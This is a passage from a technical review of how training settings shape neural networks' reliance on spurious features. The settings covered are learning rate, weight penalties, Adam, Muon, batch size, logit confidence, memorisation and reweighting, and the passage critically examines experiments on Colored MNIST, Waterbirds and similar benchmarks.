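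Prunability helps a network run with less compute, but it doesn't measure reliance on a spurious feature. CSI is more relevant, though the results with penalties weaken it as evidence. On Colored MNIST, sharpness-aware training and the L2 penalty reached similar accuracies (91.0% and 89.7%), but their highest CSIs were 0.51 and 0.87. A penalty may make units more selective simply by pushing small weights towards zero. Average CSI tracked use of the core feature well when only the learning rate changed, but it seems a poor guide for comparing methods.

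If the other sweeps did use a learning rate of 0.001, they measure how well each setting makes up for a rate that is too low, so they do not show how much the learning rate would matter in a network with well-chosen momentum and penalties. Whether a learning rate is high also depends on the other settings. With the common momentum of 0.9, a rate of 0.01 has the same effective value as 0.1 without momentum.

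An L2 penalty may itself work partly as a higher learning rate. In a ResNet, normalisation layers make the effective rate proportional to η/‖w‖², as Sadrtdinov and colleagues' analysis showed, and a penalty keeps the weights w short. Let g̃ be the length that the gradient would have if w had length 1, so that the actual length is g̃/‖w‖, and let a be the strength of the penalty. A gradient step adds η²g̃²/‖w‖² to ‖w‖², and the penalty removes about 2ηa‖w‖². The two balance when

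η / ‖w‖² = √(2ηa) / g̃

Raising either the penalty or η a hundredfold then raises the rate tenfold. But reaching the balance takes on the order of 1/(4ηa) steps. At η = 0.001, this is 5,000 steps for the strongest L2 penalty in the sweeps (0.05) and 2.5 million for the weakest (0.0001), so the explanation can apply only to strong penalties.

Combining a high learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the best accuracy on all three datasets, beating the high learning rate alone by 2.1 points on Colored MNIST, 1.4 on Double MNIST and 0.8 on MNIST-CIFAR. These gains are small compared with the 20 points or more that the high learning rate added on Colored MNIST and MNIST-CIFAR. The same combination lowered worst-group accuracy under group DRO, but it does not seem to harm accuracy in ordinary training, at least with the mild penalties used here.

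### Why Adam gives weak features larger steps

Adam divides a weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent magnitude. In the first step, these are equal apart from the sign, so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate η. Without the averaging over past steps, every step would work this way, and Adam would be sign gradient descent. Suppose a unit's weight on a prominent feature has a gradient of 1 at every step, and its weight on a faint feature has a gradient of 0.1. SGD moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, whereas sign gradient descent moves both equally far.

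Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, worked out how this affects the units of a two-layer ReLU network. Their inputs are points in a plane. Points labeled −1 form one cluster on the left, and those labeled +1 form two clusters on the right, one higher and one lower. Horizontal position alone is enough to classify most points correctly, but the best boundary is bent, because a point far above or below the middle is more likely to be labeled +1.

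Gradient descent with infinitely small steps makes every unit point along the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. Sign descent makes the units that raise the output point diagonally up or down, depending on their initial vertical direction. Their vertical gradient may be small, but it keeps its sign, so the vertical weight moves a full step in the same direction each time. In the units that lower the output, the vertical gradient changes sign at every step, so the vertical moves cancel and these units point left. The resulting boundary is bent and closer to the best one.

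The proof uses a linear loss, under which an example's weight in the gradient does not shrink as the network becomes confident, so gradient starvation does not contribute to this result. SGD makes little use of the weaker feature only because its steps are proportional to the gradient. In simulations with the cross-entropy loss and a finite number of examples, Adam's boundary was again more bent than SGD's, although this improved test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

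### How fair the comparison of Adam and SGD is

The differences were much larger on data with a spurious feature. In one task, the network had to tell zeros from ones and twos. All zeros in the training data had a small red patch in the corner, and all ones and twos had a green patch. Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the patch colours in the test images, where a two-layer network reached 86.0% accuracy when trained with Adam and 66.6% when trained with SGD. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images and the Adam network on 84%, which fits the theory that Adam learns a less linear rule. The Adam network learned digit shape even though no training image had a patch colour that conflicted with its digit.

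Their second image task uses Shah and colleagues' two-class images of a digit stacked on a photograph, with the digit as the spurious feature and ρ = 0.05. These are the worst-group accuracies of ResNet18, in per cent:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 71.0 | 84.7 |

An accuracy of 14.2% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the Adam network still followed the digit on most bias-conflicting images. Refitting the last layer greatly raised both networks' accuracy. With ρ = 0.01, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.2% to 71.4% for Adam and from 0% to 60.4% for SGD. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs that their original last layers made little use of, and Adam's advantage is mainly that its units encoded more of it.

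These differences are hard to attribute to the optimizer because Vasudeva and colleagues report only one learning rate per optimizer in each task, and no search over other rates. With the patches they used 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, and with the photographs they used 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. An SGD rate of 0.001 is the lowest that Barsbey and colleagues tried for ResNet18 on their ten-class version, where better rates raised accuracy by more than 20 points. The smaller batches of 32 that Vasudeva and colleagues used compensate for only a factor of three in the learning rate, so SGD might have done considerably better at 0.1.

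They did search over learning rates for both optimizers on a version of Qiu and colleagues' staircase task with ρ = 0.1. The core feature is a staircase of eight terms, and the spurious feature is a single input number. At the same training loss, Adam reached 97.9% test accuracy and SGD reached 89.6%. The core feature was easier to decode from the Adam network's units than from the SGD network's (correlations of 0.87 and 0.51), and the spurious feature was harder to decode (0.36 and 0.78). Both networks learned the spurious feature early, but the Adam network soon lost much of it, while the SGD network kept it.

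This is the best evidence that the optimizer itself matters, although the size of the effect depends on the starting weights. With three other initialisation methods, the accuracy gap was only two or three points (95.0% to 96.1% for SGD and 97.3% to 98.1% for Adam), but Adam still learned the core feature better and retained less of the spurious one.

Comparisons of SGD and Adam on established benchmarks give mixed results. For pretrained networks fine-tuned on photographs, worst-group accuracy was 71.9% with SGD and 73.4% with Adam on Waterbirds, and 67.6% and 68.2% on CelebA. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and Idrissi and colleagues' carefully tuned SGD networks scored more than ten points higher than either optimizer did here on both datasets. Adam did much better than SGD on two text datasets, with 67.2% against 54.4% on MultiNLI, where negation words are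 the spurious feature, and 69.6% against 43.7% on CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are. But SGD ran at only one learning rate on these text datasets, and its average accuracy on CivilComments was also about 11 points lower, so it may simply have trained the language model poorly.

The choice of learning rate still matters with optimizers other than SGD. Barsbey and colleagues report that ResNet18 on Colored MNIST responds to the learning rate in much the same way under Adam as under SGD. They also trained ResNet50 with PSGD, an optimizer that rescales the gradient using an estimate of the curvature. Accuracy with PSGD ranged from 24.2% to 93.1% across learning rates. Its highest accuracy was almost 7 percentage points above SGD's highest, and its lowest was more than 30 points below SGD's lowest.

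### Muon and the strength of the spurious feature

Adam equalises steps between individual weights, whereas Muon, which developers now use to train large language models, equalises them between directions in a whole layer. A layer's gradient is a matrix G = U S Vᵀ, which is a sum of patterns that each link one combination of inputs to one combination of units. The singular values in S give the strength of each pattern. Muon averages gradients over past steps, sets all the non-zero singular values to 1 and moves the weights by −η U Vᵀ. If one pattern has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, SGD moves the weights a hundred times further along the first, whereas Muon moves them equally far along both.

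The effect is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data and z_i the network's response to it. If the features do not interact, then under gradient descent with very small steps and under Muon without averaging or noise, respectively,

dz_i/dt = z_i (s_i − z_i)  and  dz_i/dt = √z_i · sign(s_i − z_i)

Gradient descent learns features one after another, in order of strength, while Muon learns them in parallel. For example, if a strong feature has s = 4, a weak one has s = 1, and both responses start at 0.01, the response to the weak feature is only 0.04 when gradient descent has learned half of the strong one. Under Muon, both responses grow at the same rate until they reach 1. The weak feature is then fully learned, and only the response to the strong one continues to grow.

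Parallel learning should help when the spurious feature is stronger, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* provides evidence that it does harm when the spurious feature is weak. The training images were MNIST digits with an added bright pixel whose position always matched the digit. A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on digit shape alone for much longer than one trained with Muon. When the pixel and the shape pointed to different digits, the final SGD network followed the shape more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

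Brightness decided which optimizer was better. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, and with a bright one Muon did. A pixel is about the simplest feature possible, but a single faint one contributes little to the input, so SGD learns it late. Simplicity and strength are therefore different things. Vasudeva and colleagues' spurious features seem to have been strong, which would explain why equalising the steps helped in their tasks. On Colored MNIST, where every pixel of the digit carries the colour, the same reasoning favours Muon over SGD at a low learning rate. (The comparison uses each network's peak during training, so it also assumes that someone stops training at the right moment.)

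Another experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* suggests that parallel learning can also encourage memorisation. A linear network had to learn one four-item mapping across seven input formats and seven output formats, but it saw only 14 of the 49 format combinations in training. When trained with SGD, the network learned the shared mapping and applied it to the unseen combinations, whereas with a simplified Muon it fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others. If this carries over to image networks, they might also memorise bias-conflicting examples more quickly with Muon, which would reduce its advantage on data like Colored MNIST.

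Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. Networks trained with Muon reportedly handle corrupted images and text better than those trained with Adam, and their features are more useful for new tasks. The paper links the second advantage to information being spread over more directions within each layer. These results are compatible with the pixel experiment because corruption and spurious features cause different problems. Corruption damages all features to some extent, so a network that uses many of them retains more usable information. A spurious feature misleads the network even when it is undamaged, so learning more features helps only if the network doesn't rely on the spurious one.

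### Small batches under Muon and under SGD

Noise changes the picture for Muon. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that small batches can restore the sequential learning that full-batch Muon lacks. Consider the sign of a single gradient a with added random noise of standard deviation σ. Averaged over the noise, it is

E[sign(a + noise)] ≈ 0.8 a/σ, if a is much smaller than σ

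Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.01 both give a sign of 1. With noise of σ = 1, the average signs are 0.08 and 0.008, so the average step is proportional to the gradient and strong features grow faster than weak ones, as under SGD. In Jacobs and Burkholz's linear model, the growth rate becomes √z_i (s_i − z_i), and adding layers increases the difference between features.

Vasudeva and colleagues saw something similar with Adam. On their dataset of three clusters in a plane, the boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full dataset. It is unclear how much noise is enough, because Muon was also trained on batches in the pixel experiment and still showed parallel learning.

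The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried. The trend was the same but tiny in a language model with 162 million parameters, where quadrupling the batch at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by 0.6%.

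When noise dominates sign-based updates, average progress per step is proportional to η√B, because the noise σ shrinks as 1/√B. The random part of each step has a size of about η regardless of the batch size, so the variance added per unit of progress is proportional to η/√B, compared with η/B for SGD. Reducing the batch from 100 to 25 is therefore equivalent to doubling the learning rate under a sign-based method and quadrupling it under SGD.

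Small batches may reduce reliance on spurious features under SGD but increase it under Muon. In Jacobs and Burkholz's model, noise cancels in the limit of very small steps, so it has no effect on the average path of gradient descent. Yet under SGD, smaller batches made Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet18 rely less on colour, and it gained 22 points on Colored MNIST. The gain must come from something the limit leaves out, such as the way finite noisy steps interact with the curvature of the loss. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* proves an effect of this kind for linear models. Under Muon, small batches should instead strengthen the preference for whichever feature is strongest in the data, which in Colored MNIST is probably colour. Jacobs and Burkholz's experiments concern effective rank, accuracy and the recovery of sparse solutions, so this prediction still needs a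 test on data with a known spurious feature.

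## How confident errors on rare examples come to dominate the gradient

Training settings that enlarge a network's updates usually make it rely less on colour, and faster training alone doesn't explain this. Barsbey and colleagues propose that large updates make the network overconfident in its colour rule. Its mistakes on the few bias-conflicting images then produce such a large loss that these images dominate the gradient and push the network away from colour.

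### The proposed chain of events

The explanation starts with a network that has learned colour but not yet shape. A high learning rate makes its weights and logits grow quickly, so it confidently misclassifies a red seven as a zero. Such images soon account for most of a batch's loss. They then dominate the gradient, and following it weakens the colour rule. At a low learning rate, according to Barsbey and colleagues, these images don't dominate the gradient in this way, and the network keeps the colour rule and memorises the exceptions.

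The first step is the best supported. Besides the evidence already described, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of it for networks in the nearly linear regime. If the spurious feature has strength β_s and the core feature β_c, the condition is

β_s (1 − 2ρ) > β_c

For some time from the start of training, the loss is then below ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a network that gives two labels equal probability, on every bias-aligned example and above it on every bias-conflicting example. For this to happen with ρ = 0.025, the spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core one. The margins in the theorem are averages over random starting weights.

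Barsbey and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that weights and logits grow. But larger weights don't always produce larger logits. In a ResNet, the normalisation layers cancel growth in most of the weights, so it doesn't affect the network's confidence. Larger logits must come from the last layer or from the adjustable scale factors inside the normalisation layers.

### How the loss shifts to a few images

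The first of Barsbey and colleagues' two propositions describes what happens to the loss as confidence grows. Take a network with two labels that always predicts the bias label. On bias-aligned images, the logit of the true label is ahead by α, and on bias-conflicting images the wrong label is ahead by β. Now multiply all the logits by a factor k, the logit scale. The losses become

bias-aligned: ln(1 + e^(−kα)) ≈ e^(−kα)

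bias-conflicting: ln(1 + e^(kβ)) ≈ kβ

where the approximations hold for large k. One loss shrinks exponentially and the other grows in proportion to k. If a batch contains n_c bias-conflicting and n_a bias-aligned images, the ratio of their total losses is therefore approximately

(n_c / n_a) · kβ · e^(kα)

which grows as k e^(αk). The table works this out for ρ = 0.025 and margins of α = β = 1. The last column gives the bias-conflicting share of the gradient with respect to the margins, which measures how strongly each kind of image pulls on the network's output.

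| Logit scale (k) | Loss on an aligned image | Loss on a conflicting image | Conflicting share of loss | Conflicting share of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 30% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.05 | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 10.00 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

At k = 3, the bias-conflicting images account for most of the loss but only a third of the gradient, so training still increases the network's reliance on colour. The bias-conflicting and bias-aligned images contribute equally to the gradient at k = 3.7, the balance margin for this ρ, where the bias-conflicting share of the loss is already 79%. Bias-conflicting images can therefore account for 60% or 70% of the loss while the gradient still reinforces the colour shortcut.

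The bias-conflicting images' share of the loss exceeds their share of the gradient because an image's loss can grow without limit, whereas its pull on the margin cannot exceed 1. At k = 3, a bias-conflicting image already has a pull of 0.95. Beyond that, its share of the gradient grows almost entirely because the pull of the bias-aligned images shrinks. At k = 5, one red seven pulls harder than 99 red zeros together (0.99 against 0.66).

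If the larger scale comes from the last layer, the gradient that reaches earlier layers is also multiplied by k. In the example, the net push on those layers' weights is 0.24 towards colour at k = 1, 0.09 away from it at k = 5, and 0.25 away from it at k = 10. The push away from colour in a very overconfident network can therefore be about as strong as the push towards it in an unconfident one.

The proof assumes that all bias-aligned images share one margin. Barsbey and colleagues say this loses no generality, but in a real network the least certain images would determine how fast the aligned loss shrinks. Suppose 1% of the bias-aligned images are ambiguous, with a margin of zero. Scaling the logits doesn't change their loss, so at k = 10 the bias-conflicting share of the gradient is about 84% instead of 99.8%.

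### How a high learning rate could raise the logits far enough

The proposition takes the logit scale as given and does not show that training ever reaches a scale at which the gradient reverses. With very small steps on averaged gradients, training wouldn't reach one, because the colour rule stops growing at the balance margin. The network has to overshoot that margin for the bias-conflicting images to dominate the gradient.

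A small calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose the features entering the last layer stay fixed, and colour shifts them by a vector u, in one direction for one colour and in the opposite direction for the other. One step on the average gradient then changes the margin on bias-aligned images by

η ‖u‖² (1 − ρ − ψ(γ))

where γ is the current margin and ψ(γ) the probability of the true label, as before. The last layer of ResNet18 has 512 inputs, so ‖u‖² could be large. If it is 200, the first step at η = 0.1 takes the margin from 0 to 9.5, far beyond the balance margin. The return is slow, because the bracket can't fall below −0.025. The margin drops by at most 0.5 per step, and by less as it nears the balance margin. It needs about sixteen steps to get back to 3.7, and during that time the bias-conflicting images dominate the gradient. At η = 0.001, the first step raises the margin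 by only 0.095, and the margin approaches its balance value from below without passing it.

This is a toy model with an assumed feature size, but it shows why the learning rate could affect more than the speed of training. Only the network with the high rate reaches logit scales where the rare images outweigh the rest in the gradient. If the rate changed only the speed, both networks would pass through the same scales.

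### A second proposition and what it assumes

A gradient dominated by red sevens could act on the whole network, including any units that already detect shape. Barsbey and colleagues argue in their second proposition that it acts mainly on the spurious part. They write the network's output as a sum of a core part, a spurious part and a remainder. On bias-conflicting images, the core part favours the true label and the spurious part favours the bias label. They then compare the length of the gradient for the weights of each part, added up over a batch, and conclude that

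(gradient on spurious part) / (gradient on core part) grows as e^(αk)

The proof starts from the gradient on a confidently misclassified image, which for either part is approximately

k (∇f[b] − ∇f[y])

where f[b] and f[y] are that part's contributions to the logits of the bias label and the true label. For the spurious part, this grows in proportion to k. For the core part it is zero, because the definition of the decomposition says so: the core part has "converged to a stable decision making rule", which means that changing its weights slightly does not change f[y] − f[b]. Only the bias-aligned images still contribute to its gradient, and their contribution vanishes as k e^(−αk).

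Much of the conclusion is therefore an assumption. By definition, the core part receives no gradient from the red sevens, and the proposition can't explain how a network learns shape. Taken literally, the assumption would also make the core part's gradient zero on bias-aligned images, because a part that ignores colour responds to a red seven as it does to a seven in the usual colour. The ratio would then be undefined.

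Without the assumption, the exponential ratio disappears. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the core part adds m_c to every margin and the spurious part adds or subtracts m_s. Each image then pushes on m_c and m_s with equal strength, so the ratio is 1 at every logit scale. At m_c = 0, m_s = 5 and ρ = 0.025, however, the net push is 0.031 upwards on m_c and 0.018 downwards on m_s. The red sevens push the network towards shape as well as away from colour. This result is more useful for the explanation than the proposition itself, because a network that only lost its colour rule would not classify anything better.

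Evidence for the decomposition is mixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar also observed separate core and spurious subnetworks in their simulations, but the core weights kept growing after the spurious ones had levelled off, the reverse of what the definition requires. Barsbey and colleagues support the decomposition with the survival test, but a filter can stay class-dominant while its weights change a lot, so the test doesn't show that the core part had stopped learning.

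### Loss share and accuracy across training runs

The main evidence for the explanation as a whole is a positive correlation between unbiased accuracy and the highest share of a batch's loss that came from bias-conflicting images at any point in a training run. Barsbey and colleagues found this correlation when they trained ResNet18 at a range of learning rates on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and MNIST-CIFAR. They report similar results for ResNet18 on Double MNIST and ResNet50 on Colored MNIST. Attribution maps recorded during training are also consistent with the explanation, since only the network trained at a high learning rate moved away from its early reliance on colour.

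In Barsbey and colleagues' plot for Colored MNIST, the axis labels for the maximum loss share run from 0.7 to 0.9, so even at low learning rates the bias-conflicting images, a fortieth of the total, produced something like 70% of the loss. In a ten-class network that uses only colour, the gradient turns at a loss share of about 86%. The low-rate runs may therefore have stayed below the turning point while the high-rate runs passed it, which would fit the explanation well. The comparison is rough, though, because the real networks were also learning some shape and the share in a single batch depends on how many bias-conflicting images it contains.

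But the correlation doesn't establish the cause. The learning rate was varied, and any two quantities that rise with it will rise together. Batch noise, say, could have made a network stop relying on colour, even if the network also went through a phase of large logits that had no effect on this. Barsbey and colleagues call the correlation very strong but give no coefficient, and they acknowledge that their work is far from a complete explanation.

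To test whether confident errors reduce reliance on colour, one could change the scale of the logits while keeping the effective learning rate fixed. In training at a low learning rate, one could multiply the logits by a constant k. This multiplies the gradient by k, and the effect of each weight change on the logits by k again, so the learning rate would have to be divided by k² to keep the network's outputs from changing faster. In training at a high learning rate, one could cap the logits. If confident errors are the cause, multiplying the logits should reduce reliance on colour and capping them should restore it.

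Focal loss comes close to testing the later part of the chain, because it shifts the gradient towards misclassified images without requiring large logits. On Colored MNIST it did almost as well as a high learning rate, so giving the rare images more weight seems sufficient there. On MNIST-CIFAR it fell 7 points short, so a high learning rate probably does something more there.

Results on batch size are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The loss share in the first proposition depends on the logit scale and ρ, not on batch size, so full-batch gradient descent at a high learning rate should also benefit from confident errors. But *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that this setup does not give the same benefit and may even increase reliance on the shortcut.

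That work attributes the benefit to a hidden penalty in SGD. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) had shown how such a penalty arises. When the learning rate η is small but finite, the average path of SGD follows a smooth descent on the original loss plus a term that grows with the lengths of the batch gradients. For small batches, this term is proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size.

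The two accounts overlap. While a network confidently classifies images by colour, the batches with the largest gradients are those with several red sevens, so the penalty also falls mainly on confident errors. But the penalty shrinks once the network fits those images by any means, including memorisation, so it doesn't by itself explain why the network would start using shape.

### Memorising the exceptions

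ResNet18 classified every training image correctly at both low and high learning rates, so the difference must lie in how it fitted the exceptions. If it got nearly all bias-aligned test images right, its unbiased accuracy of 68.3% at the worst learning rate implies about 65% accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, and 91.5% at the best rate implies about 91%. By this estimate, the network fitted roughly 530 of the 1,500 exceptions at the worst rate, and 140 at the best, in a way that did not generalize to new images.

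Memorised images should be easy to disturb, because nothing but their individual details supports the prediction. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested this on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. After training had converged, he blurred each training image enough to remove fine detail but keep coarse structure and colour, and checked whether the predicted label changed:

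| Training group | Images | Predictions changed by blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Predictions on the bias-conflicting groups changed about ten times as often. Kumar concludes that the network classifies the large groups by a shared rule and fits the others one by one. He then used the changed predictions to rebalance the training data without group labels, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the true group labels, it reached 85.8%.

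The large contrast in the table doesn't necessarily reveal memorisation, because a network that had properly learned to recognise waterbirds would also produce it. Blurring removes the details of the bird but leaves the colour of the background. Without those details, the network would fall back on the background colour, which gives the wrong label for a waterbird on land and the right label when bird and background agree.

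Blurring new test images could show whether the fragility comes from memorisation or from the core feature. The network correctly classified 77.8% of the test landbirds on water and 57.3% of the waterbirds on land, and it can't have memorised any of these images. If blurring changed its predictions on them just as often, the core feature itself would be fragile. The experiment used one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur. It did not vary the learning rate, so the claim that low rates in particular lead to memorisation rests on the gap between training and test accuracy.

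### An explanation based on margins

A simple linear model shows why memorising exceptions can be easier than learning the core feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each input a core coordinate equal to the label y, a spurious coordinate equal to the bias label times B (a scale factor such as 10), and many coordinates of random noise. The core coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly.

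A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such inputs, with 300 coordinates and ρ = 0.1, reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the correlation was reversed, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It got about 90% of bias-aligned test inputs right and about 30% of bias-conflicting ones, although its training loss was near zero on both groups.

The paper's explanation relies on a known property of gradient descent. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, training on the cross-entropy loss gradually turns its weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the core coordinate needs a weight of 1. Because the spurious coordinate is large, the classifier can reach the same margin on bias-aligned examples with a much smaller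 weight, and it can use the noise to fit the other examples.

Suppose the inputs have 10,000 noise coordinates, B = 10, and ten of about a thousand training examples are exceptions. A spurious weight of 0.13 gives bias-aligned examples a margin of 1.3 and the exceptions a margin of −1.3. The noise weights can correct the exceptions if they are a small multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. If these weights have a combined length of 0.08, they raise each exception's margin by about 2.6 and change the other margins by about 0.08 in either direction. Every margin is then above 1, and the squared length of all the weights is 0.024, compared with 1 for the core solution. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious coordinate than on the core one if the exceptions are few and B and the number of coordinates are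 large enough. The result does not require more weights than training examples.

As a remedy, they propose making all margins equal. A classifier that uses only the core coordinate gives every example the same margin, and they prove that no other linear classifier does so when there are more examples than coordinates. They therefore tried several losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling, a penalty on the squared logits which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced to counter gradient starvation. With settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, spectral decoupling raised worst-group test accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA.

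Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate combined with strong weight decay has a similar effect, because unstable training keeps the network from maximising its margins. Of two such combinations on CelebA, the one with the higher rate and stronger decay had a worst-group accuracy 20 points higher. At its best checkpoint, the loss was about 0.4 on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, which means that the network typically gave the true label a probability of about 67%. This network was not confident, whereas Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to overconfidence.

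Barsbey and colleagues reply that the similarity in losses does not extend to their data. They divided the average loss on bias-aligned examples by the average loss on bias-conflicting ones, so that equal losses would give 1:

| Dataset | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0039 | 0.0034 |
| Double MNIST | 0.0095 | 0.0000074 |

On both datasets, the losses were further apart at the high learning rate, although the difference on Colored MNIST is small and has no error bars. High learning rates can therefore reduce reliance on a spurious feature without making the losses similar.

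The reply is weaker against the claim about margins, because a ratio of losses also depends on the scale of the logits. For a confident correct prediction with margin γ, the loss is about e^(−γ). Margins of 10 and 5 give a loss ratio of 0.0067. Doubling both margins lowers the ratio to 0.000045, though one margin is still twice the other. If high learning rates produce larger logits, as Barsbey and colleagues believe, the ratio would fall even if the relative margins stayed the same.

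The timing of the effect in their experiments is a better argument against the max-margin account. Training keeps moving a network towards the max-margin solution long after it has fitted its training data. But most of the difference between the learning rates must arise before then, because ResNet18's accuracy on Colored MNIST barely changed afterwards at either rate, and on CIFAR-10 a thousand steps at the high rate were enough for almost the full benefit.

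The CelebA comparison is also hard to interpret. The two runs differed in weight decay as well as learning rate, and worst-group accuracy under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over two seeds. Both runs used Adam, while Barsbey and colleagues mostly used SGD without weight decay. Both descriptions could also be right if confidence is high early in training and low at the best checkpoint.

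However, spectral decoupling improved worst-group accuracy even though its penalty keeps logits small. Small logits should prevent the confident errors that are supposed to reduce the network's reliance on colour. Large logits are therefore not necessary for reducing reliance on a spurious feature. They may be one of several ways to do it, and the one that applies when nothing else limits the margins.

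### Reweighting on purpose

Barsbey and colleagues compare the effect of a high learning rate to methods that deliberately give more weight to bias-conflicting examples, such as the one Nam and colleagues propose in *Learning from Failure*. It trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to stay biased, and its mistakes determine the weights for the second. If ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the losses of the biased and the debiased network on an image, the image's weight in training the second network is

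W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

A red seven with ℓ_B = 5 and ℓ_D = 1 gets a weight of 0.83, while a red zero with ℓ_B = 0.01 and ℓ_D = 0.5 gets 0.02. Weighting examples this way raised unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST from 62.3% to 80.5% with ρ = 0.02, and from 35.3% to 63.4% with ρ = 0.005.

The weights in *Learning from Failure* have a similar effect to the loss shares in the first proposition, but they come from one network's mistakes and are used to train a second. In ordinary training, the gradient pushes a network away from its colour rule only while the network follows that rule confidently, and the push ends once the network has fitted the red sevens, by shape or by memory. Because the weights depend on the first network's mistakes, the gradient can push the second network away from the colour rule from early on, before it has built up much reliance on colour that would have to be undone.

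This arrangement works only if the first network stays biased. Barsbey and colleagues point out that such methods rely on the default behaviour of neural networks, which changes considerably with the learning rate. To keep the first network biased, Nam and colleagues use a loss that multiplies each image's usual gradient by π_y^q, where π_y is the probability the network gives the true label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. For q = 0.5, the gradient from a red seven with π_y = 0.01 is a tenth of its usual size.

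The same loss could be used to test the confident-error explanation. With q = 1 and two labels, bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images with equally large margins each contribute equally to the gradient, so the bias-conflicting share stays at 2.5% for every logit scale in the table above. If a network trained this way at a high learning rate still stopped relying on colour, confident errors could not be the reason.

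## How a single large update can undo a unit's reliance on a spurious feature

When bias-conflicting images dominate the gradient, ordinary steps move a network away from its colour rule slowly. In the toy model of an overconfident last layer, a margin of 9.5 fell by at most 0.5 per step. About 48 of the 100 images in a batch would have to be bias-conflicting to bring it back to zero in one step. Barsbey and colleagues, however, report a unit whose use of colour dropped abruptly at one large update. They compare such drops to catapults, in which the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the loss, so training overshoots and then settles where the loss is flatter.

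### One neuron's reset

Barsbey and colleagues trained a fully connected network on Colored MNIST with a learning rate of 0.1. For one neuron, they compared the gradient of its weights with an attribution estimate of how much the neuron used the spurious feature. The estimate was rising until a large update reduced it, which they describe as a reset. They presume that errors on bias-conflicting images drove the update, but they don't break down the batch to confirm this.

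They describe a single neuron from a single run, in a network with 2,048 hidden units. They don't say how they chose it, how many others behaved the same way, or whether its use of colour later returned. The measurement is also uncertain because every coloured pixel in Colored MNIST is also part of the digit's shape. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they use the class-selectivity index because attribution is unreliable for single neurons when the core and spurious features overlap. Making the same plot for Double MNIST, where the two features occupy different pixels, would avoid this problem.

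The choice of network also raises doubt, because its unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST varied by only about 3 points across learning rates, while the ResNets' varied by 23 points or more. Either such resets were rare, or they did little to reduce the whole network's reliance on colour.

A reset could still help if it happens repeatedly. Suppose an update removes the spurious part of the output completely and leaves a core part that adds m_c to every margin. The push that rebuilds the spurious part is then

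(1 − 2ρ)(1 − ψ(m_c))

where ψ(m_c) is again the probability of the true label. For ρ = 0.025, this is 0.475 if the network has learned no shape, 0.11 at m_c = 2 and 0.017 at m_c = 4. The push towards the core part also changes. It is 0.05 while the colour rule sits at its balance margin, and jumps to 0.5 when that rule disappears, because the bias-aligned images are uncertain again and contribute to learning shape. A reset would therefore interrupt gradient starvation. Colour would start to grow back, but more slowly each time if shape had advanced in between.

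Barsbey and colleagues interpret the process as a recurring "lottery ticket" scenario. In lottery-ticket pruning, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced in 2019, researchers train a network, delete its smallest weights, return the others to their starting values and train again. The analogy is loose, because pruning deletes weights permanently, whereas a reset unit can learn colour again. Pruning also selects weights by size, regardless of which images the network misclassifies. Finally, pruning returns the surviving weights to their starting values, while in the proposed scenario the spurious units are reset and the rest continue training.

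### The catapult in a two-layer network

The catapult has a much firmer theoretical basis. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, derive it in a network small enough to solve. It has n hidden units without ReLU, input weights u and output weights v. There is one training example, with input 1 and label 0, so the output and the loss are

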